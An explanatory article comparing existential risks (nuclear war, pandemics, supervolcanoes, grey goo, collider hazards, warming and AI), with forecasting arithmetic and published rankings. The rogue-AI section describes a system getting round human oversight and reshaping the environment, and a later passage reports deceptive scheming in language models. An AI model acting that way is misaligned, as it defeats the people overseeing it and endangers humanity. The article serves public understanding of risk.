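# Rogue AI, grey goo, runaway warming and other existential threats compared

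## The hazards and the terms used to compare them

Human extinction means the death of every human being. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Over the last several decades, academic interest in both has grown into a field called Existential Risk Studies. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* divides the field's hazards into those from outside human activity, such as supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts and exploding stars, and those that people create or worsen, such as nuclear war, pandemics, rapid climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

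Lists of hazards overlap but are not identical. Pielke writes in *Global Existential Risks* that the US Congress asked for an assessment of six: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by RAND, an American policy research organisation, covers the same six. Academic reviews include more hazards. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) also covers machines that build things atom by atom and accidents at particle colliders.

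### What each hazard would do

A nuclear war could begin with a deliberate attack, a false alarm or a local conflict that escalates. Blast, fire and radiation would kill many people at once. In the gravest forecasts, smoke from burning cities, industrial plants and oilfields would then rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing harvests to fail across much of the world. Scientists call this nuclear winter, and most of its victims would starve.

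A supervolcano is a volcano that can eject more than about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material in one eruption. It needs no human trigger. Sulphur from the eruption would form a haze high in the atmosphere and kill people through cold and hunger, much as nuclear winter would. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted on this scale about 74,000 years ago.

An engineered virus is one that someone has altered, for example to spread more easily or kill more often. It could escape from a laboratory, or a state or small group could release it on purpose. A bad enough outbreak could also stop the supply of food, water and power. Biologists have recently warned of a related hazard, mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. These would be synthetic microbes whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them.

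Grey goo is the popular name for hypothetical nanomachines, machines on the scale of molecules, that consume living matter to copy themselves. A design error or a deliberate release would start the copying. The number of machines would double with each round, and if nothing stopped the doubling, they would use up plants, animals and people.

The collider hazards are two hypothetical objects, strangelets and micro black holes. A strangelet is a lump of matter made of up, down and strange quarks, whereas ordinary matter contains only up and down quarks. If a collider produced a sufficiently stable strangelet, it might convert the matter it touched into more strange matter, and eventually the whole planet. A micro black hole produced in a collider might fail to evaporate, sink into the Earth and consume it from within.

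Two different warming hazards have similar names. In a runaway greenhouse, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and this feedback continues until the oceans have evaporated. Nobody could survive that. Severe warming is a large rise in temperature that eventually levels off, and it would kill through drought, flood, heatwaves, famine and disease. Feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost can make severe warming worse without causing a runaway greenhouse.

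Rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop or correct. It need not be conscious or hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system as means to some other task, depending on the system and its constraints. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's example of how people would die, a system treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets round it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard for whether anyone survives. Unlike a volcano, rogue AI has no killing mechanism of its own, so it would have to work through something else, such as a pathogen, existing weapons or the environment.

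Malicious use of AI is a separate hazard, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a virus. The system does what its user wants. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy institute IISD, the *International AI Safety Report* lists malicious use as one category and places loss of control under another, malfunctions. The distinction matters for counting because a virus that a terrorist designs with AI can be counted under both AI and pandemics.

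The closest official term to rogue AI is "loss of control", which is broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people might passively cede control, that systems might actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals, or that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. The last case has elements of both rogue AI and misuse.

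### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Forecasters want a definition of extinction that someone could in principle check, and they commonly use a world population below 5,000. Hadshar notes that the 2022 tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used this threshold. A question that lbiii (2024) wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus uses it too. With some 8 billion people alive, reaching it would mean losing 99.99994% of them. This is still a little weaker than true extinction, since a few thousand survivors might recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that for the species to end, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

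Most forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history qualifies. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed roughly a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. The 1918 influenza was fast enough but killed only between 1% and 5%.

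Other definitions are much looser. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one that starts at ten million deaths, a toll eighty times smaller, or ten trillion dollars of damage. The US law that Pielke quotes gives no number and refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization". Metaculus has a question on whether the population will fall by 10% within five years, which is a stricter test than 10% of people dying, because births offset some of the deaths.

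Existential risk covers more than extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simple definition of an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the species. The species will end some day whatever anyone does, so the concern has to be with a premature end, and humanity could also lose its long-term prospects without dying out. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real say over the long-term course of events and any means of getting it back. Disempowered people might all be alive and even prosperous.

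This makes estimates hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted estimates in *The Precipice* are for existential catastrophe, which Hadshar points out is strictly broader than a human population below 5,000. The confusion is worse with AI. "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends badly, can include extinction, disempowerment or collapse, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it.

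### The arithmetic

The basic calculation has two factors:

probability of extinction = probability of the event × probability that everyone dies if it happens

*Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2019) gives an example for biological attack. An extrapolation from historical data puts the annual chance of an attack that kills more than 5 billion people at about 0.0000014, and the chance that such an attack leads to extinction at 10%. Multiplying the two gives an annual chance of extinction from such an attack of about 0.00000014, or one in seven million.

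Most disputes are about one factor or the other. If a strangelet began converting the Earth, everyone would die, so the second factor is one and the dispute is only about whether the event can happen. Nobody doubts that a nuclear war can happen, so the dispute there is mostly about whether anyone would survive. Metaculus has a question on the second factor alone, which is whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. The forecast was 22%, which implies that even a disaster that killed 95% of people would probably not cause extinction.

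The first factor depends on how the event is defined, and the second must use the same definition. "A nuclear war" might mean one warhead or several thousand, and a stricter definition makes the event rarer and its survivors fewer. For AI, the second factor also covers many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain from a hazardous process to real-world effects, large-scale spread, the failure of intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the failure of recovery. Each link needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not establish the others.

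Then there is time. Suppose an event has the same probability p every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance of at least one occurrence in a century is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to about 63% over a century, whereas adding the annual risks would give 100%. A risk of 0.1% a year compounds to 9.5%. For smaller annual risks, multiplying by 100 is accurate enough.

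Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, reverses the formula, using 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) to turn a risk P over n years into a yearly one. Ord's overall estimate of one in six for the coming century becomes about 0.18% a year. Both versions of the formula assume that the yearly risk is constant, which is doubtful for any hazard that depends on technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) instead splits the years to 2100 into an earlier period and a later "time of perils", gives each its own yearly rate, and multiplies the chances of surviving each period.

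Published figures give risks over years, decades or centuries. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* bounds the annual danger from particle accelerators, while Ord considers the next hundred years and many forecasts stop at 2100. The table puts a few figures on the same scale.

| What the figure measures | As published | Per century | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 1 in 8,700 | ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
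| Impact of an asteroid wider than 1 km | 1 in 120,000 a century | 1 in 120,000 | ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Ord |
| Eruption on the scale of Toba | one every 60,000 to 6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | ÓhÉigeartaigh, citing Rougier and colleagues |
| Extinction from a biological attack | about 1 in 7 million a year | about 1 in 71,000 | Besiroglu |
| Destruction of the Earth by an accelerator | at most 1 in a trillion a year | at most 1 in 10 billion | *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* |

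Per century, the limit for all natural causes is about fourteen times the asteroid figure, although the top two figures as published could suggest that asteroids alone are seven times as dangerous as all natural causes together. Even per century, the rows do not measure the same thing, because those for asteroids and eruptions give the chance of the event, not the chance that it would kill everyone.

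### Five questions for ranking hazards

Probabilities this small, for events this rare, are hard to judge directly. Asking what they are based on is easier, and five questions cover most of what there is to ask.

1. Does physics allow it? For strangelets, micro black holes, grey goo and a runaway greenhouse this comes before everything else, and a firm "no" would end the discussion.
2. How often has it happened? Geologists can count large eruptions. Nobody can count past rogue AIs that killed a species, so for new technologies the base rate (how often events of a given kind have happened in the past) is missing or has to come from some loose analogy.
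3. Would anyone survive? People live on every continent, on remote islands and in submarines. A hazard that kills 90% of them is a horror without precedent and still leaves 800 million alive.
4. Does anything work to defeat human defences? A volcano does not respond to what people do about it. An attacker with a virus can choose one that resists the available vaccines, and a rogue AI might plan against each countermeasure.
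5. How good is the evidence? ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that extinction research always faces at least one of three difficulties: events so rare that the data are thin, developments with no precedent at all, and several risks that interact. Two hazards can carry the same published probability when one figure comes from a catalogue of asteroid orbits and the other from an expert's hunch.

Physics and past frequency help estimate the chance that an event happens, while possible survivors and adversaries help estimate the chance that it kills everyone. How far either estimate can be trusted depends on the quality of the evidence.

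People who have thought hard about these hazards still disagree about how to rank them, and there are three competing views. The first puts rogue AI and engineered pandemics at the top. Ord's estimates belong to this tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks. The second puts existing dangers first, above all nuclear war and climate change. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) selects climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI in military decision-making. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than AI doom. The third view is that the published estimates are too high, or have too little evidence behind them to support any ranking of extinction risks.

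## The case for putting AI and engineered pandemics first

Toby Ord estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century, and AI and engineered pandemics account for roughly four fifths of it. Nick Bostrom's earlier classification, published in 2002, included both hazards but placed others above them.

### Three rankings, 2002 to 2020

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed eleven kinds of sudden disaster that could end intelligent life on Earth, roughly in order of probability, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Bostrom reasoned that a destructive self-copying machine looked much easier to build than a defence against it, and that governments would struggle to control a technology that needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Nuclear war came second, and the possibility that the world is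 a computer simulation and its operators switch it off came third. Badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, was fourth, and an engineered virus was fifth. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off the list because he considered them too unlikely to kill everyone.

He gave no figure for any single hazard. He thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and he called this a subjective opinion.

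Six years later, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to guess the chance that each hazard would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. Ord published his own table of estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020 and went through it in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

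| Hazard | Bostrom's rank, 2002 | 2008 median: a billion dead | 2008 median: extinction | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1 | 10% | 5% | part of "other" |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI | 4 | 5% | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 5 | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nanotechnology accident (grey goo) | 6 | 1% | 0.5% | part of "other" |
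| Natural pandemic | 9 | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 10 | no question | no question | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Climate change | 11 (runaway only) | no question | no question | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcano | left out | no question | no question | 1 in 10,000 |
| All wars, including nuclear | no entry | 30% | 4% | no entry |
| Nuclear terrorism | no entry | 1% | 0.03% | no entry |
| Total | at least 25% | no question | 19% | 1 in 6 |

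Nanotechnology fell furthest in the rankings. It headed Bostrom's list and tied with AI in the survey, but by 2020 it no longer had its own estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) notes that Ord put it in a group of "other" human-made risks, along with permanent dystopias, alien microbes and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group 1 in 50. Technical doubts about whether nanomachines could work may explain some of the fall.

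AI climbed from fourth place to joint first and then to first alone. Part of its rise from 5% to 10% may come from a change of definition. The survey covered extinction before 2100, whereas Ord estimated the broader risk of existential catastrophe over a full hundred years. The same change should also have raised the figure for nuclear war, but Ord's figure is a tenth of the survey's.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how lethal respondents thought each hazard would be once under way. The median probability they gave for AI killing a billion people equals the median for AI causing extinction, as if any AI disaster on that scale would kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the extinction median is a fifth of the billion-death median. The ratio is a tenth for nuclear war and a hundredth for natural pandemics. Respondents gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing a million people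 and AI only 10%, but they considered AI far more likely to cause extinction.

This was an informal poll, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating its results with caution. They left out blank answers, and if any of those meant zero, the medians may be too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also likely to worry about it more than most. Bostrom (2013) cautions in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that their views may not represent those of experts in general.

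### The reasoning behind the order

Humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, from which Ord infers that all natural risks together come to only about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the total existential risk is anywhere near one in six, nearly all of it must come from human activity. Ord therefore concludes, in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), that human-made risks should get most of the effort.

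New technologies have short track records. The nuclear age is about eighty years old. If the risk of catastrophe were a constant one in six per century, humanity would still have about an 86% chance of surviving eighty years, so having survived this long is weak evidence of safety. Engineered viruses and advanced AI have even shorter histories. Bostrom adds that people usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, which doesn't work if they can't recover from the first error. Ord believes that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, which he writes in *The Precipice* (2020) "has grown only falteringly, if at all".

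Engineered viruses and AI stand out because a person, or the AI itself, may be pursuing a goal that human defences obstruct. The lack of a track record does not by itself make a technology dangerous. Particle colliders are also new, and Bostrom ranked physics disasters only eighth.

All three rankings give this great weight. Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental release sixth. He thought careful engineers could prevent most accidents, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. The survey's median estimate of extinction risk is ten times higher for nanotechnology misuse than for an accident, and forty times higher for engineered pandemics than for natural ones. In Ord's table, engineered pandemics are more than three hundred times as great a risk as natural ones.

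Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the gap is so large because evolution favours pathogens that spread. A natural pathogen kills its host only to the extent that killing helps it spread, while a weapons designer can aim directly at killing people. Defences such as vaccines may also fail. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who accidentally produced a form of mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

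The weak point in the case for engineered pandemics is that the same group may seldom have both the motive and the means to kill everyone. Ord acknowledges that a cult bent on killing everyone would have far fewer resources than an army. An army, however, has an obvious reason not to release a pathogen that would also kill its own side.

People control what happens on Earth because they can reason, communicate and work together in ways that other animals cannot. The argument for putting AI first is that a system more intelligent than humanity would take that advantage away. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

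Ord's figure for AI is the product of two judgements:

50% (people create something more intelligent than humanity this century) × 20% (humanity then loses control of its future) = 10%

Anyone who now thinks the first step is nearly certain and keeps Ord's 20% for the second gets a risk of about 1 in 5. The 20% is harder to check because it is a judgement about a transition that has never happened.

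### How much error the ranking can bear

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a reader could accept everything he writes about the science without being compelled to accept the numbers in his table. He published them because words such as "serious" could mean any probability from one in a million to one in ten. He assumes in his estimate of one in six that people will respond to the danger. If they mostly keep ignoring it, he puts the risk at about one in three.

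He also wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would not change the main result, because engineered pandemics at a third of Ord's figure would still be about 1.1%, while nuclear war at three times his figure would be 0.3%. AI and engineered pandemics could swap places. But Aird doubts that anyone can know these risks to within a factor of three. If the errors were tenfold, nuclear war could overtake engineered pandemics.

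Aird also finds it unclear what Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned AI" covers. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. He does not say whether the estimate includes these, so it may cover rogue AI alone or several AI hazards together.

The published estimates are also not independent of one another. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of them, warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers. Bostrom wrote the 2002 list and helped run the 2008 survey, so the agreement among the three rankings is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

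The ranking also covers a whole century. In EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, an interview about the 2008 conference, Bostrom names nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse as leading dangers in the near to medium term. He treats the risks from powerful future technologies separately.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The view gained public support in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with more than 300 signatories (Fortune, 2023). The signatories call for making it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and they name pandemics and nuclear war as dangers in the same group.

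The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the technique behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did some people known for work on other hazards, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders had not signed.

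The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, and it does not distinguish rogue AI from malicious use. It also does not rank the hazards, so someone who thinks nuclear war is more dangerous than AI could still sign it. The organisers went further in their press release headline, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The list of signatories is good evidence that many leading AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but it does not support any particular figure, including Ord's 1 in 10.

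### Ord's reassessment and later supporters

Ord reassessed four of his hazards in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk. He judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, while for pandemics and AI he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

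On climate, he pointed out that emissions were well below the worst of the standard scenarios. The United Nations' climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the top of the old range.

Nuclear war looked worse to Ord than it had in 2020. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. His 2020 estimate was low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow. Even so, his figure for nuclear war would have to rise more than thirtyfold to match the one for engineered pandemics.

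On pandemics, he noted that several Covid vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but that spending on future defences was weak and chatbots might help more people make a pathogen. He also said that when he wrote the book, one of his biggest worries was research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 interview, where he attributed little of the risk to such research because an escaped strain would still be unlikely to kill everyone.

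When Ord wrote the book, he had in mind game-playing AI systems that try to beat an opponent. By 2024, language models had replaced them at the front of the field. Ord considered this partly good news, because language models were not inherently agents pursuing goals and had absorbed a great deal about human values from human writing. He considered the race between the largest technology companies bad news. But according to Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), a summary of a later podcast interview, he now sees goal-seeking and even deceptive scheming in language models, and attributes it to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

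Some researchers give much higher estimates than Ord's. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This is five times Ord's estimate, which covers a broader set of outcomes.

Others argue that the risk deserves attention even without a confident estimate. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In support of such work, Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure includes only people alive now. Counting future generations as well, as Bostrom does, would make it far larger. The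 calculation depends on whether mathematical research could lower the probability by that much. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute although he does not share Tsimerman's level of concern, and until recently he worried more about climate change.

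## The case for putting nuclear war and climate change first

Many people who study global catastrophes put nuclear war and climate change ahead of AI and engineered pandemics. Their argument starts with the fact that nuclear weapons and warming already exist, whereas Ord's estimate of the risk from AI depends on a future invention. The Global Challenges Foundation cites an estimate of 12,241 nuclear weapons in the world, more than 90% of them Russian or American. It also reports that the average global temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 level.

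There are also known ways to reduce both dangers. RAND lists reducing the number and power of warheads, civil defence and food stockpiles as measures against nuclear war, and a wide range of technical and regulatory ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It knows of no credible way to prevent a supereruption. Its table marks response and recovery for AI as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain to plan for.

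This is a good argument about where to spend money and effort, but knowing how to reduce a hazard does not make it more probable. Someone could accept all of Ord's probabilities and still work on nuclear war because that work seems more likely to succeed.

The argument from measurement also has a gap, because nobody can measure the chance that a government will use its warheads, even though the warheads themselves can be counted. RAND reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%, and considers the true figure unknowable. The best-measured part of climate change is the warming so far, which is far from enough to kill most people. Warming severe enough to do that can only be forecast, and RAND groups extreme climate change with AI and deliberate pandemics among the hazards whose uncertainties may never go away.

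### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known expression of this view is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for humanity's self-destruction. The clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which scientists from the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945. In January 2026, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board moved the clock four seconds forward, the closest it has ever been to midnight (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

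The Doomsday Clock's time is a judgment rather than the result of a formula. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the artist who drew the first clock in 1947 put its hands at seven minutes to midnight partly because it "looked good" to her. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then decided every move until he died in 1973. Today the board's 18 experts, whose backgrounds range from diplomacy to nuclear science, meet twice a year and consult colleagues, including several Nobel laureates. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, confirmed in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board does not get the time by feeding data into computers. According to an interview in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the experts have to decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

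The clock's setting is therefore a judgement about direction, and nobody can convert it into a probability. In 1991, after the Soviet Union collapsed, it stood at 17 minutes to midnight. That is twelve times the present distance, but the world is not necessarily twelve times as dangerous now. The two settings also cover different hazards, because the Bulletin only began to consider climate change in 2007.

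The 2026 statement discusses nuclear weapons first, then climate change, biological threats and AI. The board gives no probabilities, so the order indicates emphasis at most. The board cites three conflicts in 2025 in its discussion of nuclear weapons: Russia's war in Ukraine, fighting between India and Pakistan, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) adds that India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours before a ceasefire, and that it was unclear after the strikes on Iran what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons. China was also adding warheads rapidly, and New START, the American-Russian arms treaty whose expiry had worried Ord, was days from expiring.

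The climate evidence is mostly measurements. Carbon dioxide had reached 150% of its preindustrial level, sea level was the highest on record, and Europe had suffered more than 60,000 heat-related deaths for the third time in four years. The board lists four biological threats: mirror bacteria, pathogens designed with the help of AI, state weapons programmes, and the decline of American public health agencies, which it considers perhaps the most immediate concern.

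In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board worries that researchers or attackers could use AI to design new pathogens, and that commanders could rely too heavily on opaque software when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. It also expects AI-generated falsehoods to make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In nearly all of these cases, AI is dangerous because it makes another hazard worse. The board describes no scenario in which a system escapes human control, but it does not argue that rogue AI is impossible or unlikely, so its statement is weak evidence against Ord's ranking.

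The board's remedies are mostly diplomatic. It wants the United States and Russia to keep to the limits in New START, exchange data and negotiate a successor. It asks all nuclear rivals to explain their doctrines to one another and set up crisis channels. It also asks every nuclear-armed state to refrain from explosive tests. For the climate, it wants the US Congress to fund a rapid move away from fossil fuels. None of these steps requires new technology, but much of the statement describes governments doing the opposite.

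### The Global Challenges Foundation's five threats

The Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 to promote international cooperation against global risks. The Foundation defines a global catastrophic risk as any event or process that could threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. The definition has no numerical threshold and does not require extinction. The Foundation's 2026 report has chapters by specialists on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids.

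The first two chapters are largely about tipping points, thresholds beyond which an ice sheet, forest or reef shifts into a new and often irreversible state. The Foundation believes warm-water coral reefs have already passed theirs. It also reports that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits scientists have proposed for pressures such as freshwater use and ocean acidification.

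In the chapter on weapons, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes how a conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 of the strategic bombers in Russia's nuclear forces. Wan argues that if Russia had mistaken the attack for a Western attempt to weaken those forces, the result could have been catastrophic.

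The AI chapter is about a similar danger. Software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions could raise a false alarm, or speed up a crisis so much that leaders authorise a strike before they understand what is happening. The chapter includes a scenario in which people watch an escalation they started and cannot stop. This comes close to loss of control over AI, but the software would need no goals of its own, and nuclear weapons would cause the deaths.

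In his foreword, Orback (2026), an adviser to the Global Challenges Foundation, calls the five "today's most threatening" global catastrophic risks. This would be hard to defend as a ranking by probability, since Ord puts the risk from asteroids far below that from natural pandemics, yet the report gives a chapter to asteroids but not to natural pandemics. The Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) had chapters on pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI in general, and short pieces on black holes and nanotechnology. The 2026 edition covers biological weapons only in its chapter on weapons of mass destruction.

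Asteroids are more useful to the Foundation as an example of good preparation. In January 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth. This was above the 1% threshold for a formal warning, so the United Nations notified its member states. The estimate rose to 3.1% and then fell to 0.004% within a month of the warning. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide and could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometres from the impact.

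The Foundation points out that no comparable procedure exists for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that help regulate the climate, although it considers that risk far higher. The contrast is a strong argument for better climate institutions, but it has little bearing on extinction, since there is no obvious way that either this asteroid or a change in ocean currents could kill everyone.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

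The American law behind RAND's 2024 assessment asks about the next 30 years. RAND judged each hazard by four kinds of consequence:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude
- damage to ecosystems
- disruption of economies and governments
- loss of human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings

It did not rely on deaths alone, because a disaster that killed relatively few people but halted organised society could still be a catastrophe.

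RAND also declined to rank the six hazards by probability. The evidence for several of them is so thin that RAND would have little confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. The hazards also arise in very different ways, and RAND believed that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. The table gives RAND's main findings.

| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade |
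|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths, possibly extinction | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Climate change | Deaths, damage to ecosystems, slower growth | 2°C likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Rising |
| Pandemics | Mass illness and death, economic disruption | Natural pandemics increasing; little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | Worsening of other hazards, social breakdown, disempowerment | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
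| Asteroids and comets | Possibly extinction, from a large impact | An object about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to ecosystems, leading to deaths and instability | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Steady or falling |

The four rising risks all come at least partly from human activity, which fits Ord's view that people now create most of the danger. RAND mentions possible human extinction in its summary of nuclear war but not in its summary of climate change. Most deaths from a nuclear war would be indirect, for example through nuclear winter. RAND considers warming of 2°C catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. Warming above 4°C could be catastrophic, and some climate researchers argue that such cases get too little study.

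RAND does not settle whether AI should rank below nuclear war. The permanent disempowerment of humanity would also be an existential catastrophe, and a "deeply uncertain" risk could have a high or low probability.

Some of the disagreement with Ord comes from counting different outcomes. Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but less likely to cause extinction.

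A short time horizon also favours hazards that already exist, because it leaves less time than a century would for new technologies to be built. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) survey of opinion on the risks for a single year, 18% of respondents chose economic confrontation between states and 14% chose armed conflict involving at least one state.

A moral argument also supports a short time horizon. RAND describes ethical theories under which people have special duties to those alive now, particularly the most vulnerable, and quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's warning against a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Critics reply that such theories can be too partial to people who are close by. Nuclear war would kill people alive today, and so would rogue AI if it arrived within their lifetimes.

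### Hazards that combine

Listing hazards separately can also be misleading, because one disaster may make another more likely or more deadly. RAND names interactions among hazards as one of four factors that change risk, along with technological change, the state of global governance and failures of human development. The Global Challenges Foundation says damage to natural systems threatens food and water supplies, which can displace people and lead to conflict.

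The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that doubts about American protection have led some allies in Europe and Asia to consider acquiring nuclear weapons. If they did, a later border dispute or false alarm could involve more nuclear-armed states.

Invented numbers show what a ranking can miss. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% in an ordinary year and 3% in a year of severe food shortage, and that shortages occur in one year out of five. The average annual chance of war is then:

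0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

Preventing the shortages would cut this by more than a quarter, from 1.4% to 1%. But a list that sorts deaths by their immediate cause would put the whole 1.4% under nuclear war, including the part due to food shortages. Shortages could also raise the chance that everyone dies, the second factor in the basic calculation, because fewer people would survive a war that began when grain stores were empty.

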